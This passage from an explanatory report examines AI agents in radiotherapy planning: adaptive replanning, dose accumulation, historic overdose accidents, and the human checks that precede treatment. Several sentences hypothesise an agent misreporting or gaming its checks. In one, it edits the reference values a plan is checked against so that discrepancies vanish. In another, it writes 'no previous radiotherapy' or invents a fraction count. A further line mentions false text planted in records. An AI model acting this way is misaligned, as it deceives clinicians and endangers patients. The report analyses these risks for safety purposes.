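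The parotid results in the zero-shot study show how a lower average dose can mislead. Where a gland overlapped the target, physicians sometimes set no numerical limit for it, and planners concentrated on protecting other organs. The agent still tried to spare the gland, so its lower average parotid dose appears as an improvement. Whether the physicians would have agreed depends on how much sparing the gland worsened the rest of those patients' plans.

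## How agents replan during a course of treatment

The planning agents described so far optimise the dose for one planning scan, but a course of treatment can last seven weeks, and the patient's anatomy changes during it. Adaptive radiotherapy changes the plan during the course to fit the new anatomy. A group at Emory University has built an agent that would do this every day, using a scan that staff take just before treatment. Some hospitals already replan daily with commercial systems that use AI for contouring but are not controlled by a language model.

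### Slow changes and daily changes

Over weeks of treatment, head and neck tumours shrink, patients lose weight, and the salivary glands shift, as Srinivasan and Njeh (2026) describe in *Adaptive Radiotherapy in the Era of Image Guidance and Artificial Intelligence*. In the pelvis, the bladder and rectum fill differently each day, which moves the prostate or uterus.

Offline replanning takes place between fractions and suits slow changes. The team takes a new CT scan, redraws the contours, makes a new plan and has days to carry out the usual checks. It then uses that plan for the remaining fractions. Online replanning takes place while the patient lies on the treatment couch and suits changes that may be gone by the next fraction, such as a full bladder. The team usually uses the new plan for that day only.

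A better dose does not always help the patient. In ARTIX, a French randomised trial of 132 patients with throat cancer, weekly offline replanning made no significant difference to saliva flow after a year (630 milligrams a minute, compared with 584 without replanning). In MIRAGE, a prostate trial, MRI guidance allowed a 2-millimetre margin instead of 4, and moderate or worse urinary side effects fell from 43.4% to 24.4%. But Srinivasan and Njeh point out that MIRAGE tested a smaller margin, not daily reoptimisation.

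### The One-for-All agent, step by step

The Emory agent, which Pan, Luca and colleagues (2026) present in *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent*, starts from a cone-beam CT (CBCT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan that the treatment machine itself takes. A full replan goes like this:

1. The clinician asks whether the original plan is still acceptable. The agent fetches the planning CT, contours, planned dose and any MRI or PET scans.
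2. A network registers the earlier scans to the CBCT, which means it calculates how to shift and stretch them until the anatomy lines up. The agent moves the old contours and dose in the same way, and the clinician judges whether the plan still works.
3. If the anatomy has changed too much, the clinician asks for a new plan, and another network turns the CBCT into a synthetic CT.
4. The system outlines the tumour and organs on the synthetic CT, with the old contours as a guide.
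5. A dose network predicts a three-dimensional dose from the new image and contours, the earlier dose and the type of treatment.
6. If the clinician finds the result acceptable, the synthetic CT, contours and dose go to the TPS for final review and approval.

There is also a middle course, in which the system redraws the contours on the registered planning CT. The language model interprets the clinician's request and offers the result that needs the least computation first. (The paper's introduction names this model as T5-XXL, but its methods section names GPT-4o.)

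Pan and colleagues illustrate the exchange with one head and neck patient, whose clinician noticed the change and asked for the replan. They do not report how often the agent chose the right course of action. Their measurements therefore test the image and dose networks much more than the agent's decisions.

The synthetic CT is necessary because a TPS works out tissue density from the brightness of a CT scan, and scattered X-rays distort the brightness of a CBCT. Using the raw CBCT gave errors of about 20 to 22 Gy in the tumour dose. The agent's synthetic CT reduced them to about 1 Gy, while two other image generators left errors of 7 to 12 Gy. The comparison did not include the common clinical method of deforming the planning CT to match the day's anatomy. According to *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it is still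 uncertain how reliable deep-learning synthetic CTs are for calculating an individual patient's dose.

### Results on past treatment courses

The team used records of 814 treatment courses at Emory, with 17,398 CBCT scans. They trained the system on 70% of the courses and kept the remaining 244 or so for validation and testing. Medical physicists then graded the results against the original plan and a human-made reference. The ranges below are across different parts of the body.

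| Measure | Photons | Protons |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the dose reaching 98% of the PTV, whole course | 0.7–2.0 Gy | 0.7–1.6 Gy |
| Cases that kept every limit the original plan met | 93–99% | 94–96% |
| Cases comparable to the human-made reference or better | 48–72% | 56–78% |

Pan and colleagues count every case in the middle row as clinically acceptable, but between 28% and 52% of photon cases fell short of the human-made reference. They also note that the dose errors are much smaller per fraction, although the total error matters more because the patient receives the whole course. The errors are absolute values, so they do not show whether the target would get too much or too little dose.

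The agent's contours were least accurate when the anatomy had changed a lot, which is when accurate contours matter most. In those cases the agent uses synthetic CTs, on which Dice scores were about 0.71 for the head and neck, 0.74 for the lung, 0.72 for the abdomen and 0.82 for the pelvis, compared with 0.82 to 0.94 on registered planning CTs. The competing networks did worse on synthetic CTs. All the test scans were of good quality, and Pan and colleagues warn that performance drops substantially on poor ones.

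### A predicted dose is not a deliverable plan

The paper's abstract describes complete adaptive planning in under two minutes, but in that time the agent produces a predicted dose, which, like the output of other dose-prediction networks, contains no machine settings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction does not fully replace optimisation in a treatment planning system. The physicists may therefore have approved some doses that no machine could deliver exactly. The study does not report any patient being treated with the agent's output.

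Ethos, a commercial system from Varian, produces deliverable plans and treats patients every day. It follows a fixed sequence, so it is not an agent in the sense used here.

| Step | One-for-All agent | Ethos |
|---|---|---|
| Image for calculating dose | Synthetic CT generated from the CBCT | Usually the planning CT, deformed to match the CBCT |
| Contours | Networks draw organs and targets | Software draws organs and carries targets over; staff correct both |
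| Dose | A network predicts it | The TPS recalculates the original plan and optimises a new one |
| Choice of what to do | Language model, guided by the clinician | Staff choose between the two plans |

After staff choose a plan, independent software recalculates its dose. A second CBCT then shows whether the patient or the organs have moved.

Hospitals divide the approvals differently. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* describes a department where an oncologist reviews the contours and chooses the plan, and a physicist verifies the dose. *A roadmap for implementation of kV‐CBCT online adaptive radiation therapy* (Stanley, Harms and colleagues, 2023) reports that at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a physicist did the editing and chose the plan. A physician had to attend the first session of a conventional course and one session a week after that, or every session if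 the course consisted of a few very large fractions.

*Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer* (Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained radiation therapists at Amsterdam UMC took over after five supervised sessions per patient. They used a traffic-light protocol to decide when to continue, when to consult an expert after treatment, and when to stop and call an oncologist or physicist immediately.

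### How long the checks take

Three hospitals have published detailed times for Ethos. *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) gives the times for Saarland University Medical Center in Germany.

| | Amsterdam (medians) | Alabama (means) | Saarland (means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Cervical cancer, 744 sessions | Mixed, 1,045 sessions | Prostate cancer, latest sessions |
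| Contour review and correction | 10.0 min | 9.5 min | 10.1 min, including the scan |
| Plan review | 3.7 min, including the dose check | 5.8 min, plus 4.6 min for the dose check | Not given separately |
| Whole session | 33.0 min | 34.5 min | 23.3 min |

Replanning roughly doubled the session time in Alabama, where a non-adaptive session took 16.8 minutes. MRI-guided systems are slower, taking around 50 minutes for the abdomen and pelvis, according to *Diagnostic CT–guided online adaptive radiotherapy for locally advanced colon cancer*.

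Pan and colleagues compare the agent's two minutes with the several hours that conventional replanning takes. In Amsterdam, however, automatic contouring took a median of 1.4 minutes and plan optimisation 2.6, or about 4 minutes of a 33-minute session, so even an instant replan would only shorten the session to about 29 minutes. Contours that needed fewer corrections would save more time, but Pan and colleagues do not report how long clinicians took to check or correct the agent's contours.

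### Checking while the anatomy moves

An organ may change while staff check its contour. Valencia Lozano, Buss and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and dosimetric impact of intra‐fractional bladder changes*, compared scans from before and after adaptation, which took about 20 minutes, in 183 fractions. Full bladders grew by an average of 3.4 cubic centimetres a minute, compared with 0.8 for bladders that patients had emptied beforehand. At the average rate, a full bladder would grow by 34 cubic centimetres during a ten-minute contour review.

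When the target was a full bladder, the median share of the high-dose planning target volume (PTV) receiving at least 95% of the prescribed dose fell from 94.0% to 86.6%. The clinical target inside it remained covered, so the margin was large enough. A smaller margin would spare more healthy tissue but leave less time for checking.

In Amsterdam, part of the uterus lay outside the PTV in 8.1% of sessions just before treatment and in 11.2% afterwards. The part outside was usually small and far from the visible tumour. Staff tried corrections such as moving the patient or asking her to empty her bladder, but in 27 of the 57 sessions where they did so, part of the uterus was still outside the PTV after treatment. In two fractions in the colon cancer study, a second scan about 12 minutes after the first showed that the approved plan was no longer valid, and staff cancelled treatment. One prostate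 patient in Alabama urinated during planning, so the team had to start again, and the session took about 90 minutes.

Skipping the contour review would be a poor way to save time. The Alabama team edited at least one contour in every adaptive case. Barten and colleagues cite a study in which plans based on unedited AI contours did worse than plans based on corrected ones, especially for mobile targets such as the uterus. They add that nobody knows which edits matter for the dose, and suggest correcting contours mainly when target coverage is at risk. That could save several minutes, but a tired or hurried reviewer would have to judge which errors are harmless, and automation bias would make them more likely to leave the contour alone.

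Staff at Saarland found a safer way to save time. They had been drawing the back wall of the rectum by hand. Using a simple rule to derive it from the rectum contour cut the average time from scan to finished contours from 16.0 to 10.5 minutes. The physician still reviewed the contours.

Some checks don't fit into the session. In Alabama, physicists measured the original plan before treatment, but they checked each adapted plan only with a software recalculation before the beam went on. They measured the first 20 adapted plans after delivery, and then a random selection for three months.

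### Adding up the dose

With a new plan every day, no single plan shows how much dose each piece of tissue has received over the course. Dose accumulation estimates it by following the tissue from scan to scan:

$$D(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} d_k\big(\phi_k(p)\big)$$

Here p is a point on the planning CT, φ_k(p) is registration's estimate of where the same tissue is on day k, d_k is the dose delivered there, and N is the number of fractions.

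Suppose one patch of the rectal wall receives 3 Gy on Monday and 1 Gy on Tuesday, and its neighbour receives 1 Gy and then 3 Gy. Each patch has received 4 Gy. Adding the highest dose from each day would give 6 Gy, which no tissue received. But if image registration swaps the two patches on Tuesday, the calculated totals will also be wrong, with 6 Gy for one patch and 2 Gy for the other. The same registration error can hide a real hot spot.

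*Pelvic dose accumulation accuracy in a CBCT based online adaptive radiotherapy system* (Byrne, Ray and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors by deforming CT scans by known amounts and having Ethos calculate the movement. On an unchanged prostate scan, version 1.1 calculated that prostate tissue had moved by up to 3.3 millimetres, and version 2.0 by up to 19.2. Across both versions, Ethos gave the wrong status for 52 of 858 clinical goals (6%), reporting 41 of them as met when they were not. The main test used only one prostate patient and one cervical patient, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

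Specialists disagree about whether clinics should be required to accumulate dose in this way, and Zhong, Pursley and Rong (2024) debate the question in *Deformable dose accumulation is required for adaptive radiotherapy practice*. Zhong argues that it gives a more accurate total, while the opposing argument is based on registration errors. When these errors tend to produce false passes, an accumulated dose can be a useful warning that an organ is near its limit, but it is weak evidence that the organ can safely receive more.

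### One mistake or the same mistake every day

In a course of 60 Gy in 20 fractions, a single error of 0.3 Gy at one point leaves the total dose there off by 0.3 Gy. If independent errors of that typical size occur in every fraction, some cancel out, and the total is typically off by 0.3 × √20, or about 1.3 Gy. If the same error recurs in the same direction in every fraction, the total is off by 6 Gy, a tenth of the prescription.

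An extra 6 Gy in a single fraction would be worse still for healthy tissue. With α/β = 3 Gy, spreading the extra dose over all 20 fractions raises the EQD2 of the course from 72 to 83.2 Gy, while giving it all at once raises it to 90 Gy. However, staff are far more likely to notice one fraction of 9 Gy instead of the planned 3 Gy than a course of 3.3 Gy fractions.

Daily replanning limits some errors to a single fraction. A badly drawn contour on the planning scan affects every fraction of a conventional course, but a slip during online editing affects only that day's treatment. Errors can still recur if the contouring software makes the same mistake each time, such as always stopping short of the top of the uterus. A wrong objective in the original plan can also recur, because Ethos optimises each day's plan for the same clinical goals.

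Both patterns appear in Byrne and colleagues' results for version 2.0. They measured the share of points where the accumulated and true doses agreed within a combined tolerance of 3% and 2 millimetres. For the cervical patient, agreement was 92.4% to 99.1% in individual fractions and 99.2% for the total, which means many of the errors cancelled out. For the prostate patient, it was 87.2% to 90.2% in individual fractions and still only 88.8% for the total.

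Between sessions, when no patient is waiting, staff can look for repeated errors. In Amsterdam, experienced therapists reviewed contours every week. In Alabama, an oncologist verified the targets before the next treatment. This check came too late to correct the fraction already given, but it could prevent the same mistake the following day.

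## How a wrong recommendation becomes a wrong dose

Staff who review a week of contours can find errors that show on a scan, but an error that began in the medical record, before anyone drew a contour, may not be visible on the scan. The treatment machine can then deliver the plan accurately and still injure the patient.

### A missed earlier course

Suppose a woman has a painful metastasis in a vertebra of her upper back. Six years ago another hospital irradiated a tumour in her chest, and a stretch of her spinal cord received 45 Gy in 25 fractions. The only mention of this in her current record is in a scanned letter. An agent searches the hospital's own treatment database, finds nothing, and writes "no previous radiotherapy" in its summary, although the search showed only that this database listed none.

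The oncologist then accepts a proposal of 30 Gy in 10 fractions, which looks ordinary because it is a common schedule for pain from bone metastases. The spinal cord runs directly behind the vertebral body, so part of it receives the full 30 Gy.

| Step | What it relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The hospital's treatment database | No earlier course found |
| Prescription | Usual schedules for a painful bone metastasis | 30 Gy in 10 fractions is one of them |
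| Contours | The anatomy on the new scan | Vertebra and cord outlined correctly |
| Plan | A cord limit of 45 Gy, meant for a first course | 30 Gy, so the plan meets the limit |
| Quality assurance | The dose that the TPS calculated | The machine delivers it accurately |

For the spinal cord, oncologists commonly assume an α/β of 2 Gy. The earlier course then has an EQD2 of 45 × 3.8/4 = 42.75 Gy, and the new one has 30 × 5/4 = 37.5 Gy. Each looks tolerable alone, but the sum is 80.25 Gy.

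In 2006, Nieder and colleagues published a cumulative limit based on 78 patients who had received radiation to the spinal cord twice. They judged the risk of paralysis small if the two courses added up to an EQD2 of no more than 67.75 Gy, neither course exceeded 49 Gy, and at least six months separated them. (They stated the limits as biologically effective doses of 135.5 and 98 Gy, which are twice the EQD2 when α/β is 2 Gy.) The woman in the example meets the second and third conditions, but her total is 12.5 Gy over the limit. No one can calculate that total without knowing about both courses.

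The sum of 80.25 Gy is correct only if both courses hit the same stretch of cord. If the beams from the earlier course ended two vertebrae higher, the true total could be much lower.

If the agent had found the letter, the limit would have left an EQD2 of 25 Gy for the new course, or about 23 Gy in 10 fractions. The optimiser was given no such limit, but a planner could have asked the TPS to hold the cord at 23 Gy while giving most of the vertebra 30 Gy. The oncologist could then have decided whether the loss of coverage next to the cord was acceptable.

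### Why later steps hide the first error

A plan that has passed four more steps seems safer than one that has passed none. Whether it is safer depends on whether those steps could have failed because of the error. If E is the error and the checks are independent of each other given E, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{all passed})}{P(\text{not } E \mid \text{all passed})} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \prod_k \frac{P(\text{pass}_k \mid E)}{P(\text{pass}_k \mid \text{not } E)}$$

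In the example, the prescription, contours, plan and quality assurance were equally likely to pass whether or not the patient had had an earlier course of radiotherapy, so every likelihood ratio in the product is 1. If one in 200 such patients has an earlier course that nobody found, the probability is still one in 200 after all four approvals.

Each step also removes some of the evidence. The summary replaces the letter, the prescription leaves out the summary's reasoning, and the contour records a shape but not the patient's history. When a physicist opens the plan, the screen lists the goals the plan has met, without the missing one. Someone would have to go back to the record to find the mistake, and they have little reason to do that when the plan meets every listed goal.

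A later step can also remove a warning. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016) describes an overdose at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre in September 2015. The hospital checked its calculations independently with a program called RadCalc, which can display an alert that the dose per fraction exceeds the prescribed dose by 100%. The alert disappears when an operator changes certain entries, and in this case the dose entry in the check was changed from 200 to 400 centigray (2 to 4 Gy). The inspector recommended that RadCalc's manufacturer consider further safeguards against this kind of data entry.

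An agent could do the same. If it is instructed to resolve every discrepancy before handing over a plan, it could satisfy that instruction by changing the reference value instead of correcting the plan. An agent that can edit a plan should therefore have no write access to the values used to check that plan.

### What too much or too little dose does

The harm from a dose error depends on where the dose lies on a dose-response curve. These curves are S-shaped. At low doses almost nobody is affected, at high doses almost everybody is, and in between a small change in dose makes a large difference. A common formula for the risk of damage at dose D is

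$$P(D) = \frac{1}{1 + (D_{50}/D)^{4\gamma}}$$

Here D₅₀ is the dose that injures half of patients, and γ is the steepness of the dose-response curve. Near D₅₀, each 1% increase in dose raises the risk of injury by about γ percentage points.

The risk of spinal cord injury rises steeply with dose. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2010 for QUANTEC, a project on how much radiation organs tolerate. They estimated the risk of paralysis or similar injury at 0.2% for 50 Gy, 6% for 60 Gy and 50% for about 69 Gy, when the full width of the cord receives the dose in fractions of about 2 Gy. The formula reproduces all three figures with D₅₀ = 69 Gy and γ = 4.9. Raising the dose by a fifth, from 50 to 60 Gy, multiplies the risk by about 30.

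At 80.25 Gy the same curve gives a risk of 95%. That overstates the risk for the woman in the example, because the cord partly recovers over the months and years after a first course. Nieder and colleagues' limit depends on this recovery, because 67.75 Gy in a single course would injure about 40% of patients according to the formula. Her risk can't be read off the single-course curve, but it is certainly much higher than anyone intended.

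For tumours, the curve shows the chance of control, and here too little dose does the harm. In a simple model, a tumour starts with N cells that can regrow it, and each gray kills a fixed proportion of those still alive. The expected number of survivors and the chance that none survives are

$$\lambda = N e^{-kD}, \qquad \mathrm{TCP} = e^{-\lambda}$$

TCP stands for tumour control probability. Take a billion cells and choose k so that 70 Gy controls 80% of tumours (k = 0.317 per gray):

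| Dose to the tumour | Expected surviving cells | Chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| 70 Gy everywhere | 0.22 | 80% |
| 66.5 Gy everywhere | 0.68 | 51% |
| 70 Gy, but 60 Gy in 1% of it | 0.27 | 76% |
| 70 Gy, but 50 Gy in 1% of it | 1.50 | 22% |

The last plan is the worst for the patient, even though its average dose is 69.8 Gy and it meets a goal of at least 70 Gy in 95% of the target. The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because tumours differ in size and sensitivity, which makes curves measured in groups of patients less steep than this model's. But in any model where a few surviving cells can regrow the tumour, a small cold spot can make the treatment fail even if the rest of the target gets the full dose.

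Underdosing is also harder to discover afterwards than overdosing. An overdose may cause burns or bleeding that make a doctor suspicious. But a tumour that returns after an underdose looks much like one that resisted radiation, and some tumours return even after good treatment.

### How a contour error changes the dose

The optimiser gets the patient's anatomy only from the contours. If a contour leaves out part of the tumour, the optimiser's objectives don't require any dose to that part, and they penalise dose there if the same tissue lies inside an organ's contour.

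The size of the resulting dose error depends mainly on how quickly the dose changes at that point. Over a short distance, it is roughly

$$\Delta D \approx g\,\delta$$

where g is the dose gradient in gray per millimetre and δ is the displacement of the contour. Suppose the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre between a tumour and the spinal cord, and someone draws the near edge of the cord 3 millimetres too far from the tumour. The DVH might show a maximum of 44 Gy, safely under a 45 Gy limit, while the true edge of the cord receives 53 Gy. On the far side of the cord, where the gradient might be 0.3 Gy per millimetre, the same slip would change the dose by less than 1 Gy.

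This helps explain why Buchner and colleagues found no clear correlation between geometric accuracy and whether head and neck plans met their dose limits, since an overlap score counts both errors equally.

Contours that are too large also cause problems. If an oncologist or a model outlines a round tumour with a radius of 23 millimetres instead of 20, the target volume grows by 52%, and about 17 cubic centimetres of healthy tissue receive the full dose. If an organ contour is too large, the optimiser protects tissue that doesn't need it, which may lower the dose to the tumour next to it.

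In all these cases, the treatment planning system uses the same contour to optimise the plan and to calculate the dose-volume histogram. A wrong contour therefore produces a plan that scores well against that contour. A better optimiser makes this slightly worse, because it fits the dose more closely to whatever contour it is given.

### Panama: a shortcut that doubled the treatment time

Serious accidents are rare. IPEM's *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* counted 338 UK patients affected by incidents reported between May 2000 and August 2006, or about 40 patients for every 100,000 courses of treatment. It judged 24 of the 181 incidents likely to have caused clinically significant harm. These figures are old and include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

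The best-documented planning accident happened at Panama's national cancer institute, where staff used shielding blocks to protect healthy tissue from a cobalt-60 beam. The planning system accepted at most four blocks per beam when calculating the dose distribution, but one oncologist wanted five. The International Atomic Energy Agency later sent a team of experts, and its report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), reconstructs what the physicists did.

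At first they left the smallest block out of the calculation. They understood that the patient would receive a few per cent less than prescribed, and accepted this as a temporary solution. In August 2000 they found that they could enter several blocks as one by tracing the inner edges of all the blocks in one loop and the outer edges in a second.

The calculated treatment time depended on the direction of the second loop. It was essentially correct if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice as long as it should have been if they ran the same way. The system gave no warning, and the diagram on the screen looked the same as for blocks entered properly. The new method was also quicker, so the physicists used it even for patients with only four blocks. Nobody wrote the procedure down, and staff apparently used both directions.

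Doubling the dose in each fraction more than doubles the damage. With α/β = 3 Gy, a 4 Gy fraction has an EQD2 of 5.6 Gy, 2.8 times that of the intended 2 Gy.

A second physicist at the institute checked and signed the figures copied from the printout to the patient's chart, but nobody compared the printed treatment time with a manual calculation. In February 2001, six months after the change, outside auditors tested the planning system with an open beam, a wedge-shaped filter and a single block. The measured doses agreed with the prescribed ones to within 2.1%. Nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering several blocks, so they didn't test it. The IAEA confirmed that the treatment machine was working properly and was adequately calibrated.

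The patients' symptoms eventually exposed the error. In November 2000 the oncologists noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong, because the charts matched the printouts. More patients developed symptoms in December, but the physicists did not identify the fault until March 2001. By then 28 patients had been treated with the modified method. Eight had died by the time the IAEA team arrived in late May, at least five of them probably from radiation.

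Physicists from the Pan American Health Organization recalculated the doses of 56 patients whose treatment times had come from the planning system. According to *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, only 11 had received acceptable treatment. The other 45 outnumber the 28 patients affected by the shortcut, so the shortcut was probably not the only problem.

### Glasgow: a number that changed its meaning

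In January 2006, the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow gave 15-year-old Lisa Norris too much radiation while treating her for a brain tumour. The Scottish Executive's investigation report, *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006), dates the overexposure to 5–31 January.

The prescription for this part of her treatment was 35 Gy in 20 fractions, or 1.75 Gy each. To deliver a fraction, staff set the machine's output in monitor units. They were used to receiving the number of units for 1 Gy and scaling it up to the fraction's dose. After a software upgrade, the system could transfer the actual number of units for the fraction (Epstein, 2010, *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?*). The planner treated this number as the figure for 1 Gy, so it was scaled up a second time.

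According to Science 2.0, the form showed 91 monitor units per gray instead of 54, and each fraction delivered about 2.92 Gy. She received 19 fractions before the error came to light, for a total of 55.5 Gy, which matches the figure in a BBC report archived by News Sniffer and is 58% more than the 35 Gy prescribed. Epstein's "almost twice" overstates the dose but, if anything, understates the effect on nervous tissue, since the EQD2 rose from 33 Gy to 68 Gy with α/β = 2 Gy.

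The same planner later made the same mistake for another patient, and this time a colleague noticed it. The first patient died that October. According to the Edinburgh report, she died of her tumour.

Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose* quotes the investigation's finding that the principal cause was "a single erroneous entry" on Lisa Norris's planning form. Johnson (2006), in *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment*, also lists inexperience, gaps in supervision, ineffective double-checks, and training and documents that had not kept up with the new system. Epstein mostly blames missing user tests. By his count, the department used the upgraded system five times for this type of treatment, and four of those plans went wrong. If that is right, a single test case before the change would probably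 have exposed the problem. *Lisa Norris' Death by Software Changes (2010)* raises the possibility that the hospital tested the upgrade before it decided to link the software modules, so that its tests would not have covered the new way of working.

### What carries over to agents

In both accidents, a program accepted a valid entry that meant something other than what the person intended, then calculated correctly or plausibly from it. Agents that control a TPS face this risk constantly. The UT Southwestern agents made 2,859 changes to objectives across 60 plans, which gave them many more chances than a human planner has to find a combination of settings the manufacturer never tested. They also look for ways around a limit, as the physicists in Panama did when they needed a fifth block.

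In Panama, the second physicist checked that people had copied the computer's output correctly but assumed the output itself was right. Much the same could easily happen with an AI agent if a reviewer compares the agent's summary with its plan but doesn't check the plan itself.

These errors are less likely to recur in exactly the same way, because the planning agents described so far don't trace blocks by hand or copy monitor units onto a form, and a modern department recalculates the dose with separate software. That recalculation should reveal a treatment time twice as long as intended, but not an overlooked earlier course of radiotherapy, because the second program's dose would still agree with the plan.

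Symptoms may also appear too late to limit the harm. Patients in Panama developed bowel problems within weeks, while others were still being treated, but radiation damage to the spinal cord usually appears at least six months after treatment. By then, many other patients may have had plans from the same agent.

Agents have one advantage over the people in these cases, because an agent can log every command it sends. The physicists in Panama had no written procedure, and some traced the loops one way and some the other. With a complete log, investigators who discovered a faulty command could search for every plan that contains it the same day.

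### Invented facts

Language models produce likely text, and a likely detail can fill a gap in the record. Suppose an old letter says only that a patient received "30 Gy to the spine". An agent asked for the full schedule might add a number of fractions, because schedules normally include one. With α/β = 2 Gy, the effect on the cord would be:

| Number of fractions | EQD2 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 30 Gy |
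| 10 | 37.5 Gy |
| 5 | 60 Gy |

If the earlier treatment had 5 fractions and the model writes 15, the calculation leaves out half of the earlier dose. The invented entry is harder to notice than a blank because it is a realistic schedule in the right format. In the tumour-board test by Li and colleagues, the lowest rate of unsupported claims for any model was 10%. Nobody has measured how often a planning agent would invent a dose or a fraction number.

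Someone could also deliberately put false or misleading text into a record, and an agent might act on it as if it were genuine.

### Errors passed between agents

Maniscalco and colleagues acknowledge that errors can cascade through their seven agents, and that having the agents check each other reduces this risk but does not remove it. Most of the agents start each cycle with no memory of the previous one, but the planning agent keeps its whole conversation. So a false statement in that conversation, such as a claim that lowering the rectum's objective had failed before, could influence every later cycle.

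Some information never reaches the agents. The image agent examines a fixed set of CT slices centred on the target and can't ask for others, so it may miss a hot spot outside them. If the hot spot is inside an outlined organ, the DVH agent would still receive the high dose as a number. If it is in tissue that nobody outlined, both agents could report that nothing is wrong, and the planning agent would have two reports that seem to confirm each other.

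Uncertainty is easily lost when information is copied from a summary into a form. The note "Possibly treated elsewhere, dose unknown" is useful in a summary, but if the form has a field for earlier dose and no place to record uncertainty, the note becomes a blank or a zero. The next program can't distinguish that zero from one that means the patient had no earlier radiation.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

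An agent that optimises stated goals may neglect unstated ones. In the UT Southwestern system, this problem begins before the agents make their first change. The network that predicts an achievable dose needs a dose goal for every organ, so the system enters 95% of the prescription wherever the physician has given none. In a 60 Gy plan, an organ the physician forgot to mention is therefore given a goal of 57 Gy. The agents use the prediction to judge what is achievable, so they may treat a high dose to that organ as normal. The high dose would not lower the plan's score either, because the score counts only documented goals.

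When a patient has no individual directive, the agent uses standard limits, which are reasonable for a first course of radiotherapy but dangerous for a second.

Maniscalco and colleagues had previously built a version of the network that could predict the combined dose of several plans, but they left that capability out of this system. Suitable goals were hard to extract because the physicians' records did not consistently separate limits for one plan from limits for the total. The same written limit, "cord below 45 Gy", could apply to this plan alone or to the patient's total dose from all treatments. This is close to what happened in Glasgow. The team did not test the system on re-irradiation and lists that as future work.

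Wang and colleagues found that untrained language models, asked to spare an organ without losing target coverage, often proposed changes that were too aggressive or had little effect. The advice sounded sensible, but the recalculated dose frequently got worse for competing goals, including some that the instruction had not mentioned. The team therefore argues that researchers should judge an agent by the dose its advice produces, not by the wording.

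One AI planning system asks the user to confirm each set of commands before the optimiser runs. This prevents unauthorised changes, but the user can check only the new settings, because the doses they produce aren't calculated until the optimiser runs.

### Changed behaviour after an update

The UT Southwestern agents ran on one version of a commercial model. A hospital that moves to a newer version would probably keep its written instructions, which people had adjusted to suit the old one. If the instructions called for strict rectum objectives because the old model set them too loosely, a model that tends to set stricter ones might tighten them until the target loses coverage. Yang and colleagues' experiment shows how sensitive these systems can be. Removing the explanations of the optimiser raised the pharynx dose by more than 9 Gy, with the same model and patients.

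An update to the planning system the agent uses could do similar damage. If a new release rescales the objective weights, the system will still accept a weight of 80, and an agent whose notes list 80 as the recommended weight will keep using it.

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone installing an update. One of the UT Southwestern agents writes notes on finished cases and can raise its confidence in a lesson when several sessions support it. It was inactive during the test, but the team suggests that a hospital could keep it running. If the agents keep making the same mistake, the repetition would make the mistaken lesson look better established.

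A hospital could look for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of past cases after every update and at regular intervals. The set would have to include unusual patients, such as those with an earlier course of radiotherapy or an organ with no stated dose limit. The auditors in Panama tested only standard arrangements, and the planning system passed.

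## What human review catches before treatment, and what it misses

Several people can stop a wrong contour or prescription before the first fraction. Hospitals designed their checks for plans made by people, and researchers have measured how well those checks work by studying incident reports and planting errors. Staff compare the plan with something different at each check, so no single check covers everything.

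### The checks in order

| Check | Who carries it out | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Contour approval | Radiation oncologist | The contours with the scan and the findings about the disease |
| Prescription approval | Radiation oncologist | The dose, fractions and target with the patient's record and usual practice |
| Peer review | Other oncologists, with physicists, therapists and dosimetrists | The treatment decisions with their own judgement |
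| Physics plan review | Medical physicist | The plan with the prescription, the dose limits and the department's standards |
| Independent dose calculation | Medical physicist, with a second program | Two calculations of the dose from the same machine settings |
| Patient-specific quality assurance | Medical physicist | The dose measured at the machine with the dose from the TPS |
| Checks at the machine | Radiation therapists | The patient, position and plan with the record and the planning scan |

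Some of these checks are looser in practice. In the survey *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, 19% of respondents said their clinic had a formal process for physicians to review the contours of organs at risk. Of the respondents at clinics without one, 20% said physicians rarely or never looked at those contours.

Peer review usually happens at a weekly meeting called chart rounds. According to *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology*, staff review every patient who has started treatment since the previous meeting, so a patient may already have had several fractions. In *Quality assurance peer review chart rounds in 2011* (2012), a survey of US academic hospitals, the median time spent on each patient was 2.7 minutes. Clarity PSO (2021), a patient safety organisation, distinguishes peer review from checks that compare a plan with earlier documents.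 At chart rounds, colleagues can ask whether those documents are right.

At the machine, some departments also place a detector behind the patient to measure the radiation that passes through. When a team replans with the patient on the couch, it has to fit several of these checks into a few minutes.

### Why a plan can pass its measurement and treat the wrong target

For patient-specific quality assurance, a physicist typically has the machine deliver the plan to a detector, or to a block of material that absorbs radiation much as the body does. A common rule is to pass the plan if at least 95% of the measured points agree with the TPS to within 3% in dose or 2 millimetres in position. If x stands for the machine settings, the physicist is testing whether

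$$D_{\text{measured}}(x) \approx D_{\text{TPS}}(x)$$

The aim of treatment is for D(x) to reach the prescribed dose throughout T, the tissue that needs treating, but the comparison does not include T. If the optimiser computed x for the wrong target, the plan will still pass when the machine delivers x perfectly. An independent dose calculation has the same gap because it also starts from x.

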